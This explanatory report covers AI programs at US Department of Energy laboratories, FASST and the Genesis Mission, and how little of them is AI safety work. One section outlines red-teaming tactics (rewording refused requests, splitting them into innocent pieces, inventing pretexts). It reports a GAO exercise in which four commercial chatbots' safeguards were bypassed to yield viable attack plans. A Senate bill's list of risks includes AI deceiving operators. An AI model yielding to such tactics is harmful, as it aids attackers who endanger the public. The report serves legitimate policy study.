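# AI programs at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and their safety research

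## The laboratories and the kinds of AI safety work they do

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, which have roots in the Second World War and now study subjects from particle physics to the electric grid. Three of them design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so the department has weapon data and classified supercomputers that no AI company or university has. Its two large AI programs are FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), proposed in 2024, and the Genesis Mission of 2025. Both are mainly meant to speed up science. A smaller body of work, some of it within these programs, addresses safety questions such as whether a commercial chatbot could help somebody build a bomb or whether a weapons engineer can rely on a model's answers.

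### Who owns, runs and directs the laboratories

The government owns the sites, and a contractor employs the staff. At Los Alamos, the scientists work for the contractor, Triad National Security, not for the civil service. Officials devised this arrangement for the wartime atomic bomb project. According to the Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview* (2024), the department still manages most of its laboratories this way, under "management and operating" contracts.

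Sixteen of the 17 are also legally federally funded research and development centers. The exception, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, has federal staff. According to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress (Gallo 2026), such a center may access sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not. In exchange, it must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its activities fully to its sponsoring agency. It may not use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, and it may work for other agencies only where the private sector lacks the capability.

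Those terms make a laboratory well suited to examining a company's AI model, since it has no rival product to sell. It is harder to say how independent the laboratory remains when it uses that company's models every day. The terms also limit this work, because private firms test AI models too, and a laboratory that offered only the same tests would have a weak claim to it. The case for using the laboratories therefore depends on what they know and have that others do not.

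Federal offices decide most of what the laboratories work on. Ten laboratories, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois, come under the department's Office of Science, which received $8.24 billion from Congress in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Three come under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons and works to prevent their spread. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, with its main site in New Mexico, engineers the parts around them. The other four come under other offices. One of these, Savannah River, belongs to Environmental Management, as the Department of Energy's *Office of Science Laboratories* notes. Another, the National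 Laboratory of the Rockies, appears in older documents under its former name, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The department's separate programs provide research money each year, so AI work at a single laboratory can have several funders.

### Restricted Data, clearances and computers

*Subpart A—Introduction*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines Restricted Data as any data about how to design, make or use atomic weapons, how to produce special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or how to get energy from that material. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, until the Department of Energy's Director of Classification rules on it. By contrast, most classified information in the United States becomes secret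 because an official decides, under an executive order, that it should.

The rules apply to anyone who generates such information, inside or outside government. A physicist without a clearance who worked out a weapon design at home would presumptively be producing Restricted Data. An AI developer could well be doing the same if its staff wrote detailed bomb-design questions with correct answers for grading.

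Restricted Data has three levels, based on the harm that disclosure could do. Disclosing Confidential data would pose an "undue risk to the common defense and security", disclosing Secret data would seriously damage national security, and disclosing Top Secret data would do exceptionally grave damage. A person needs one of the Department of Energy's own clearances to see any of it. Under the order that governs these clearances, *Personnel Security* (2022), a Q clearance covers Restricted Data at every level and an L clearance covers it only at the Confidential level. A Top Secret clearance from elsewhere does not give its holder a Q or an L. Each person, including a Q holder, must also have a need to know the particular information.

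Only US citizens aged 18 or over can hold either clearance. In rare cases the department grants limited access to a foreigner with unusual skills, if a mission urgently needs those skills and no qualified citizen is available. AI research employs many foreign nationals, so the citizenship requirement alone excludes a good part of the field's talent. The order also forbids clearing people in advance, whether to build a pool of cleared staff or to prepare for classified work not yet specified.

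The contractor has no say in who receives a security clearance. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*, Sandia submits a request, a federal agency such as the FBI investigates, and NNSA decides and tells Sandia the outcome without the reasons. Buildings also need a facility clearance, which the department's procurement rules, in *904.401 definitions*, define as a determination that a site may access, produce, use or store classified information.

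The laboratories' computers are divided in a similar way. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory publishes the rules for its computing zones, and *High-Performance Computing at Los Alamos* (Mohd-Yusof, 2011) describes the color-coded networks at Los Alamos at the time.

| Environment | Livermore | Los Alamos in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Collaboration zone: unclassified information, including export-controlled data, but no sensitive nuclear information | Turquoise network: for work with outside partners; no export-controlled data |
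| Controlled | Restricted zone: also holds unclassified but sensitive nuclear information, including naval propulsion data | Yellow network: behind a firewall, with strong authentication for access from the internet |
| Classified | Secure compute facility: up to Secret Restricted Data, physically isolated from the other zones | Red network: no physical connection to any other network |

"Open" means open to approved collaborators, and the laboratories differ somewhat in what they count as open, for example in how they treat export-controlled data. According to Mohd-Yusof, Los Alamos had about eight times as much classified computing power as unclassified in 2011.

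A commercial AI model normally runs on servers that its developer controls, where the developer can monitor for misuse and change the model at will. To use such a model with Restricted Data, a laboratory has to bring a copy into the classified environment. If the network there is physically disconnected from outside networks, the developer cannot use its usual methods to monitor the copy.

### Four kinds of work under one phrase

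Official documents often speak of "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The phrase covers four activities that share staff and computers but answer different questions.

One kind of safety work is testing outside companies' models for dangerous knowledge that could help someone do serious harm. For example, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA worked with the AI company Anthropic to test its model Claude for nuclear weapon information. The method is red teaming, in which experts act as an adversary and try to make a system fail or do harm. Red teamers adapt to the model's responses, whereas an ordinary exam puts the same questions to every model and counts the right answers. If the model refuses a request, they reword it, split it into innocent-looking pieces or invent a reason for asking, and keep trying until they succeed or run out of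 time. A successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less because a better team might have succeeded.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ran a covert exercise of this kind in spring 2026. Its staff gave one attack scenario to each of four models, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, without telling the developers. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that every model at some point denied a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the testers got around the safeguards each time. Two models produced plans for a vehicle bomb and two for a drone attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. GAO then showed the results to experts, who confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. The exercise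 shows that all four models' safeguards could fail, but four trials are too few to rank the models or estimate how often an attacker would succeed.

AI assurance means producing evidence that a system behaves as required in a stated use, and it concerns systems that the laboratories use themselves. In 2025 Los Alamos began running o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that researchers from all three NNSA laboratories share. The laboratory's announcement (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) listed the study of plutonium aging among the intended uses, and the laboratory has since reported that use of AI models on the machine has grown. Assurance here would require evidence that the model's contributions to a plutonium study are right, or that somebody reliably catches the wrong ones. The announcement describes the hardware and the hoped-for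 science but includes no such evidence.

Assurance is harder when there are fewer other ways to expose a mistake. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a proof-of-concept flight test vehicle that it developed on a much shortened schedule using AI, supercomputing and 3D printing. A test flight has a fair chance of exposing a bad vehicle design. But plutonium ages over decades, and a subtle error in an analysis of it could go unnoticed for years.

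AI security research deals with attacks on AI systems, such as altering an image so slightly that a person sees no change but a recognition system misreads it, or planting bad examples in a system's training data. The Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory looks for weaknesses of this sort. According to the laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the center's Photon tool assesses models for vulnerabilities on exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations a second. Security does not provide assurance, because a model that nobody has tampered with can still be wrong about subjects such as plutonium.

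Most of the department's AI effort goes into building scientific models, which is capability work. A laboratory manager at Argonne told an industry audience that his laboratory and others had built an AI model of the power grid that, in demonstration projects, did computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can (MeriTalk, *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid*). "Secure" in the article's title refers to the grid. A fast grid model may well prevent blackouts, but building one doesn't show whether AI systems are safe, and the model would need its own assurance before an operator trusted it with a city's power supply. The same is true of much of the Genesis Mission, for which the Department of Energy has organized laboratory expertise into teams for data, infrastructure, models, national challenges and industry partnerships.

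It can be hard to tell whether a project is AI safety work. Los Alamos's list of uses for Venado includes "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". That could mean safeguards on AI models, which would be safety work, or better defenses against disease, which would be useful science but not AI safety.

### What needs secrecy and what does not

If a tester asks a model how to shape a component of a nuclear explosive, a confident answer may be nonsense, a rehash of material found in any good library, or something close to the real design. A physicist without a clearance can often recognize the library material and the gross errors. But distinguishing a nearly correct design from a plausible mistake requires knowing the correct answer, which is Restricted Data. GAO's exercise also ended with an expert judging whether the plan would work, but knowledge of vehicle bombs is not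 Restricted Data.

The grades are as sensitive as the answers, because telling a developer that its model got a particular question right would confirm part of a weapon design. For the same reason, the department's classification rules include a "no comment" policy, under which people with access do not confirm the accuracy of classified information that appears in public. The questions, answers and grades therefore have to stay with cleared people, in a cleared building, on a classified computer. NNSA's laboratories have all of these in one place, along with the designers who know the answers.

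A tester also cannot solve the problem by checking each sentence of an answer against published books. Under the rules on classification by compilation, facts that are harmless individually can become classified when someone combines them, and much of what a language model does is combine scattered facts.

All this applies to a narrow range of questions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?* treats detailed weapon designs, the vulnerabilities of US weapons to sabotage and the critical steps in making nuclear material as presumptively Restricted Data. It treats mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering, biology and even general descriptions of how nuclear material production works as presumptively unclassified. Decisions about particular information can depart from these presumptions. Unclassified information can still be restricted,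 for example by export controls, which is why the controlled computing zones exist.

Testing whether a model refuses to discuss nuclear bomb design requires no classified information, and other dangerous subjects can be tested much more fully without it. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built a chemistry benchmark named DualChem with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Experts chose its 600 questions, all on chemistry with both legitimate and harmful uses, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models answered about half of the questions correctly, with the best at roughly 67%, and that they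 usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dual-use. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them beforehand, but this is ordinary commercial confidentiality and doesn't require anyone to hold a Q clearance.

Most methods for AI security and assurance are mathematics and engineering that researchers can develop on public models and publish. Examples include measuring how often a model is confidently wrong and fooling an image classifier. The work becomes secret when someone applies a method to weapon data or to a system that guards such data. Until then, a university with enough computing power could do the same research, and a laboratory's main advantage is its larger computers.

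## The FASST proposal and its safety pillar

The Department of Energy announced FASST on May 7, 2024, at an AI conference in Washington. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk asked the audience to imagine a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Helena Fu, who ran the department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, said the initiative would take on problems that private companies would not or could not invest in. A roadmap followed on July 16. FASST was still a proposal and needed authorization and funding from Congress, according to Digital Watch's *US Department of Energy proposes new AI initiative*.

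### Four pillars

The roadmap had four pillars. Under the data pillar, the laboratories would clean and organize their experimental results, classified and unclassified, so that AI models could train on them. The computing pillar would fund new, more energy-efficient supercomputers. The models pillar, officially "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems", would produce large scientific models. The applications pillar would adapt those models to particular tasks, such as finding battery materials.

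In May 2024, Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne, gave a department advisory committee figures for these plans. In *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, Stevens (2024) proposed preparing 1,000 trillion tokens of scientific data over five years. Tokens are the small pieces into which developers cut text and data for training. Meta had trained Llama 3, then a leading open model, on about 15 trillion tokens. Stevens wanted to train about ten foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) a year and estimated that FASST needed 2,000 staff.

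Stevens's schedule listed six AI hubs, three models and ten applications for fiscal year 2026, rising to 12 hubs, 12 models, 60 applications and 20,000 users by 2030. It listed no safety tests or findings for any year. Stevens raised good safety questions in backup slides at the end, such as how to assess "emergent behaviors", which are abilities that appear in a large model although nobody trained it for them. In the main talk, he complained that the government had concentrated on reducing AI's risks when it should have been investing to exploit its advantages, a problem FASST was partly meant to correct.

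### The third pillar, line by line

The department's description of the models pillar is very short. Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024) reproduced most of it in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's comment on FASST, *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security*. They call it "this safety pillar", but most of the text they reproduce is about something other than safety.

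According to one summary, the pillar's aim was to build, train, test and validate frontier-class models for science. Building and training are capability work, and testing and validation are part of developing any scientific model, since a chemistry model, for example, is useful only if it gets reactions right. Such checks can contribute to AI assurance, but they are not red teaming, and they would have covered only the department's own models.

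The next promise, which concerned only capability work, was that the models would "learn to speak the languages of physics, chemistry, and biology" and so speed up discovery.

The description mentions safety only at the end, where the department wrote that developing the models would "also provide insight into the properties of AI systems at scale", which would help people to "predict and manage emergent behaviors". Safety knowledge would thus be a by-product of building models. The idea has some merit, because outside researchers usually see only the finished version of a commercial model, whereas a laboratory that trains its own has the training data and can save copies during training to find out when an ability first appears. But somebody has to do that research, and the description includes no team, method, budget or deadline for it.

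Apart from model building, the pillar consists of routine testing of the department's own models and a hope of learning something about emergent behavior. Other readers interpreted it similarly. Utility Dive, a trade publication, summarized the pillar as accelerating discovery across all branches of science, and the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood as "Develop frontier models for science".

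The department was already doing more safety work than this outside FASST. An October 2023 executive order had directed it to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and to develop guardrails against those threats. NNSA was red teaming models under that order when Turk announced FASST.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

On July 10, 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to establish FASST. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in appropriations acts.

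The bill went further on safety than the roadmap did. Two of the five tasks it listed under the models pillar were safety work. The department would have had to set up research on AI risks, reliability and alignment, which the bill defined as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions. It would also have had to develop ways to release open scientific models responsibly and keep classified ones secure. Two other tasks, advancing the science behind frontier AI and building foundation models, were capability work. The remaining task was to develop "counter-adversarial" AI against threats to areas such as infrastructure and nuclear nonproliferation, which is mainly a defensive use of AI.

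A separate part of the bill created an AI Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Program. The energy secretary would have run it in consultation with the defense, homeland security and commerce secretaries and the heads of the intelligence community and the National Security Agency. The program had to draw up a taxonomy of risks that included, at a minimum, AI's ability to:

- generate information at a given classification level;
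- help generate nuclear weapons information;
- help create chemical, biological, radiological and other threats, including threats to infrastructure;
- help create malware and other serious cyber threats;
- undermine public trust in AI or in national security;
- deceive a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise work against an operator's goals;
- act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions.

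The items on deception and autonomy go well beyond nuclear secrets, because they cover harm that an AI system might cause without a malicious user. But the bill required little of the program. The taxonomy was its only specific product, and it had no deadline. The bill directed the secretary to "evaluate and mitigate" risks but did not require any tests, set thresholds for action, or oblige AI companies to hand over their models.

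The bill also set aside no money for the risk program. It did set aside at least $30 million a year for each of at least eight AI research centers, or $240 million in all, and at least 10% of total funding, another $240 million in a full year, for education and training. The centers could have studied safety but were not required to. Congress would have learned how much the risk program spent only after the fact, from an annual report.

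The U.S. Senate energy committee approved an amended bill on November 19, 2024, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracker page *Department of Energy AI Act*. The text the committee reported two days later kept the risk program but removed the funding.

| Provision | July 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization for FASST | $2.4 billion a year for five years | None |
| AI research centers | At least eight, with at least $30 million a year each | At least eight, with no minimum sum |
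| Education and training | At least 10% of the money | No set share |
| Risk program | Seven listed risks, no set sum | Nine listed risks, no set sum |

The new risks were AI's vulnerability to data theft or tampering by hackers and a catch-all for unforeseen risks. The committee also added "secure" or "cybersecurity" in many places. The only funding authorization left in the bill was for reviewing laboratory visitors from certain foreign countries.

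The House had a smaller bill, for $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030, that included risk management among its subjects, according to a machine-generated summary in *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. A House committee approved the bill by voice vote on September 25, 2024, according to Congress Docket's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

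### What respondents said about safety

In September 2024 the Department of Energy asked the public for advice on FASST. Its notice contained 16 questions, only one of which was about red teaming and safety tests. Another was about how to weigh the benefits of publishing scientific models against the risks to national security. Most of the rest concerned data, computers, applications, staff and partnerships.

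Hanke and colleagues supplied much of what the pillar lacked on testing. They advised the department to decide which abilities of a model could lead to a pandemic, and then to set measurable risk thresholds before testing. Each threshold would be tied to a response, which could range from screening users to stopping development. They also recommended that the tests be repeatable and come before a model's release. Setting the thresholds in advance matters because a developer that sees the results first can find reasons to tolerate a bad one.

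They also warned that the tests themselves could be dangerous. A detailed report of how a biological model failed could help someone misuse it, so the department should keep such details secret. Where laboratory work was unavoidable, testers should use harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. Testers should also check what a model could do in combination with other models and automated laboratories. Building FASST's models would have created new safety work of this kind, since Stevens's list of possible models included one for biological systems that would cover synthetic biology and protein design.

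The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) asked the department to test for technical failures that can occur without a malicious actor, as well as for misuse. It recommended working with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI, and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Respondents disagreed most about openness. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wanted FASST's work to be public by default and suggested red teaming with help from the open-source community, arguing that more people looking at a model will find more of its flaws. Hanke and colleagues favored sharing most biological data but wanted to restrict the most sensitive kinds, such as data linking a pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads. They also opposed publishing the weights of any model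 that someone could modify to create a pandemic risk. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can retrain it.) They cited a version of Meta's open model Llama 2 that was significantly more likely to give information on biological weapons after someone removed its safeguards.

Mozilla's argument is persuasive for a model of battery chemistry, where misuse is unlikely and outside scrutiny helps. It is much weaker for a model that can design viruses, because attackers can also use a flaw that the public finds after release, and nobody can recall the published weights. The Center for AI Policy suggests that test results should determine how much of a model the department releases, which would allow for both cases.

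### The case for FASST and the objections

One argument for FASST was public access to computing. According to the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI* (2024), the department owned the two fastest public supercomputers in the world and let US researchers and companies use them. In its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024), Public Knowledge supported FASST as a way to build federal expertise and public AI infrastructure.

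The laboratories' secure sites were another advantage, since models could be trained there on classified data that no company may hold. But Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that keeping all such models at one department could give adversaries "a single point of attack". A spy who stole a model trained on many secrets might extract a good number of them.

Stevens also argued that regulators would need expertise independent of the industry, and that the department could provide it as a "trusted neutral party". This is a strong argument for having the laboratories test companies' models. It is a weaker argument for FASST as a whole, because a department that builds its own frontier models is not neutral about them, and the safety pillar included no outside check on those models.

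FASST's goals were vaguest on safety, where the department offered nothing that anyone could count or check. Stevens's targets for data, computers and models were fairly precise. Critics nonetheless found the goals vague. Lockwood quoted the promise of "AI-ready" data and added "whatever that means", although he thought AI governance was the most compelling of the promised outcomes.

Overlap with industry was also a problem. Fu answered that FASST would build scientific models and leave chatbots to companies. But Stevens proposed building applications on existing open models at first and switching to better ones as they came along, and Los Alamos has since run OpenAI's o3 on Venado for scientific work. As commercial models become more capable at science, it gets harder to justify spending public money to train separate ones, except for models that need data the government can't share.

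The most damaging objection to FASST was that it lacked money. Kaushik called the president's budget request of $455 million a starting point and thought FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. Even the $12 billion in the bill would have fallen short of that, and Congress never passed the bill. In November 2024 Lockwood wrote that he could not give a schedule for FASST because nobody had funded it.

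### What became of the name and the parts

In December 2024 the Department of Energy reopened its request for comments until February 17, 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest". The department's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) still described FASST as a proposed initiative. The new deadline fell four weeks after the Biden administration left office, and the new administration did not adopt the name. Its own program, the Genesis Mission, replaced FASST in late 2025.

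The Department of Energy soon returned to model building. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) sought public comment in December 2025 on partnerships to develop transformational AI models. AI-FORTS, a program of the department's energy security office, also addresses some of the bill's concern with infrastructure. According to the department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*, the program evaluates and counters AI-enabled threats to energy systems and protects the AI used to run them.

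The FASST page's old web address now leads to the Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?*, which uses "super intelligence" as a broad term for AI. Its section on responsible use lists adversarial testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyber threats to the power grid, along with testbeds, privacy tools and assessments of models' scientific abilities. The list is more concrete than the FASST pillar's, but it omits alignment research and the risks of deception and autonomous action that the Senate bill named.

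## The Genesis Mission and where safety sits in it

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The mission adopted most of what FASST had proposed: preparing the government's scientific data, training models on it and running them on the department's supercomputers. One of FASST's pillars had "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its name, but the order does not contain the word "safety" and uses "risk" only within "risk-based", in two clauses about security measures.

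### What the order requires

The order, printed as the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the energy secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform, which should offer researchers:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing;
- AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves) to explore designs and automate research;
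- tools for prediction, simulation and design;
- foundation models for each scientific field;
- access to federal, open, proprietary and synthetic data;
- tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI directs or assists.

The last item gives the platform physical effects. An agent could choose the next experiment and a robotic laboratory could run it, with little human involvement in between.

The order sets a series of deadlines, and only one of them involves security.

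| Deadline | Task for the energy secretary |
|---|---|
| 60 days (January 23, 2026) | Propose at least 20 science and technology challenges |
| 90 days (February 22) | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 days (March 24) | Choose the first data and models; plan how to bring in outside datasets, "with appropriate risk-based cybersecurity measures" |
| 240 days (July 22) | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic, AI-directed experiments |
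| 270 days (August 21) | "Seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| One year (November 24), then yearly | Report to the president |

The other security clauses mostly govern who may use the platform and what data they may access. The secretary must run the platform under the rules on classification, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. Outside collaborators must follow "uniform and stringent" data access processes and comply with privacy and export-control law. The secretary must also set up procedures for the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users. The order is less strict about other federal agencies that contribute data, since officials need only encourage them to take security measures.

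These clauses address a real danger, because a platform that combines the laboratories' data could give spies a single point of attack, as a critic feared FASST would. But the clauses have little bearing on what an AI system does once an approved user runs it, and even a thoroughly vetted chemist can act on a bad answer. The order does not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities, measure how often they are wrong or decide which experiments an agent may not run.

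The yearly report to the president must cover six subjects, including the platform's status, research results and partnerships. Security breaches and model failures are not among them, though the secretary could choose to include both.

The order repeatedly tells officials to act consistently with existing law, so the usual rules on laboratory safety and export control still apply, but most of those rules assume that a person designs the experiment. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI called the order a timely opportunity for the work still needed to modernize oversight of dual-use research (research with both beneficial and harmful uses) as AI and automated laboratories speed up science.

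### The parts of the platform

In March 2026 slides for grant applicants, the Department of Energy divided the platform's development among three groups under a common technical leadership. The department made the first awards for building the platform in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

The Office of Science funds two of the groups. The Transformational AI Models Consortium writes reusable software for building models and preparing data, and works with the teams studying particular scientific problems. The American Science Cloud connects computers, data and models so scientists can use them through common interfaces. Its 17 initial partners include the supercomputing centers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, the network that links the laboratories, and the company General Atomics, which contributes a digital twin (a computer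 replica) of its DIII-D fusion device.

NNSA funds the third group. The slides describe that group's relation to the other two as "strong collaboration" and say that NNSA will handle the mission's security-focused challenges through a separate mechanism. NNSA's Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories also lead projects in the open program.

The Genesis Mission Consortium, which is easy to confuse with the models consortium, recruits companies and universities as partners. It has working groups on model development and validation, data, computing, and robotics.

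### The safety teams and the red-team claim

The models consortium has a team named "Safety and Security" and another named "Model Evaluation". The slides list no leader, test or publication for either, and the names are ambiguous. In a science program, "Model Evaluation" more likely means checking whether models get their physics right than looking for dangerous abilities. Such checks help with assurance but have little to do with misuse. "Safety and Security" could mean red teaming or controlling who can copy a model.

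The consortium's teams produce software components for others to reuse, so the safety team may well build something like a filter or a monitoring tool. Whether the scientific teams must use it would matter as much as its quality, and the slides include no such requirement.

Another of the consortium's teams is named "AI Self Improvement", also without explanation. If it works on models that help to train or revise themselves, the safety team would have to repeat its tests after each round of changes, because the model that passed would no longer be the one in use.

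The slides are more specific about the cloud's security, listing authentication, access control, secure enclaves (walled-off computing areas for sensitive material) and "risk ownership", which in cybersecurity usually means a named person is responsible for a given risk. The cloud's framework for agents includes "telemetry and control", which should let operators record what an agent does and intervene.

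Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the mission, has made the strongest claim that protection is part of its design. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil said that all of the mission's work has had "a red-team, blue-team element" from the start, with a blue team defending against a red team. According to FedScoop, the teams simulate AI attacks on their own systems, learn from the results and try again. Gil had just seen demonstrations that already included this element, and he said that the most powerful AI available would both attack and defend.

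Gil was talking about AI-driven cyberattacks, so his red teams test the platform's defenses, which is AI security work. NNSA's red teams test what commercial chatbots will tell a user who wants to build a weapon. Even if the platform survived every simulated attack, it could still host a model that gives a fusion engineer a wrong answer or helps a malicious biologist. Gil, who directs the program, did not say how many attacks the teams had tried or how many had succeeded, so the claim rests on his word.

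### Whether the plan and the demonstration appeared

FedScoop described the March deadline as one for a cybersecurity strategy to protect the platform's datasets. The order's wording is narrower, calling for a plan to bring in outside data with suitable cybersecurity measures. According to the March slides, a department-wide expert group was still "devising" a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting, which may be the same plan or a broader one.

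By July, the Department of Energy had promised the winners of the first research awards access to the platform (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). The projects involve 342 institutions, 157 of them companies. The announcement does not describe how the department vets them or mention a finished plan. This is weak evidence that no plan exists, since officials have good reason to keep a detailed plan private to avoid helping attackers. But without more information, outsiders can't judge whether the vetting meets the order's "highest standards".

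It is also unclear whether officials demonstrated the platform on one of the challenges by August 21. Gil told FedScoop that the department would show an early version during 2026. The July promise covered agent frameworks, models from industry partners and supercomputer time, so parts of the platform were presumably working or close to it. But the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), an overview page that the department last changed in September 2026, still described the platform as something the mission "is building".

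### Looking for safety in the 26 challenges

The department announced 26 science and technology challenges in February 2026, and the slides list 18 of them. Applicants could seek grants for 17 of these, including fusion, critical minerals, quantum algorithms and predicting the water supply. The other is a plan to digitize eight decades of nuclear research into a secure, searchable database.

None of the 18 is aimed at the safety or security of AI. The words "safer" and "securing" appear in the titles, but they refer to nuclear energy, mineral supplies and American leadership in data centers. The remaining eight seem to belong to NNSA's security-focused set. In that area, the slides mention uses of AI such as assessing nuclear threats, analyzing intelligence, and designing and manufacturing for nuclear deterrence. These are national security uses of AI, and each would need its own assurance.

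In addition to the list of challenges, the department's grant competition included four topics that serve the whole platform. One of them, "Cybersecurity for AI-driven Science Workflows", covers AI security. A workflow here is a series of research steps, such as collecting data, running a simulation and choosing the next measurement, and AI performs some of them.

### Counting the projects

The July announcement covered 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) added 12 larger awards and six small ones. The department put the first-year total at 297, one more than the sum of these figures.

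At least nine of the 278 July projects, about 3%, study the safety, assurance or security of an AI system, judging by their titles in the Department of Energy's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026). This count excludes projects that only use AI to make something else safe, such as a nuclear waste site, and projects whose titles describe only a scientific model with good error estimates.

| Lead researcher | Subject, going by the title | Kind of work |
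|---|---|---|
| Marwan Krunz | Resistance of scientific AI workflows to adversarial attack | Security |
| Jiang Li | Guardrails that protect the integrity of AI-driven workflows | Security |
| Qinghua Li | Resistance of power grid AI models to adversarial attack | Security |
| Xiaorui Liu | AI agents that defend other AI agents in scientific work | Security |
| Bogdan Nicolae | Tracing threats through records of where data came from | Security |
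| Habeeb Olufowobi | Trust and resilience for AI in facility control systems | Security and assurance |
| Stephanie Schuckers | Isolated computing enclaves with AI-mediated access | Security |
| Jinzhen Wang | Assurance for scientific computing, with agents managing errors | Assurance |
| Jielun Zhang | Adversarial robustness | Security |

Seven more titles are borderline. David Gleich at Purdue proposes a way to trace the sources behind a scientific model, which could help explain the model's errors. Two Johns Hopkins projects would develop "verifiable" agents for cooling data centers and "verified" physics code. The others concern a robot that handles laboratory tools, "safe AI" for grid operations, a "secure" human-in-the-loop system for licensing nuclear plants, and a "cyber assured" digital twin for small reactors. The main product of each appears to be the scientific or engineering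 tool. Including all seven would raise the count to 16, just under 6%.

Titles are a crude guide, because a team building an AI system for nuclear licensing might spend half its time checking the system's answers without mentioning this in the project's title. The count also leaves out the October awards. The ones the department described include a digital twin of a fusion device, tools for designing enzymes and a shared platform for running particle accelerators autonomously, all of which are capability work.

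### What the nine projects do

Universities lead most of the nine projects, with laboratories as partners, and Argonne leads Nicolae's. Jiang Li's project at Old Dominion University is a nine-month feasibility study with Jefferson Lab, a national laboratory in Virginia that runs a particle accelerator. The project's guardrails, which Li calls "physics-aware", are meant to detect cyberattacks and manipulated data. The idea is attractive because forging a set of sensor readings that agree with one another and with the laws of physics is much harder than forging a single reading.

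Olufowobi's project deals with AI in EPICS, control software that many accelerators and telescopes use. Dallas Innovates' *UTA Lands DOE Genesis Mission Award to Keep AI Honest* described it as a "safety layer" and reported $750,000 in federal funding. The University of Texas at Arlington's *UTA selected for landmark DOE AI initiative* (2026) lists Los Alamos among the partners. Schuckers is working with Oak Ridge scientists on air-gapped enclaves, which, like the laboratories' classified computers, have no physical link to outside networks (UNC Charlotte, 2026). The difficulty is moving large amounts of experimental data in and out without letting in an attack.

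Krunz's tools are meant for wider use, including in fusion energy, power grids and climate science, according to the Arizona Technology Council. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* includes Qinghua Li's grid project among the projects the laboratory contributes to.

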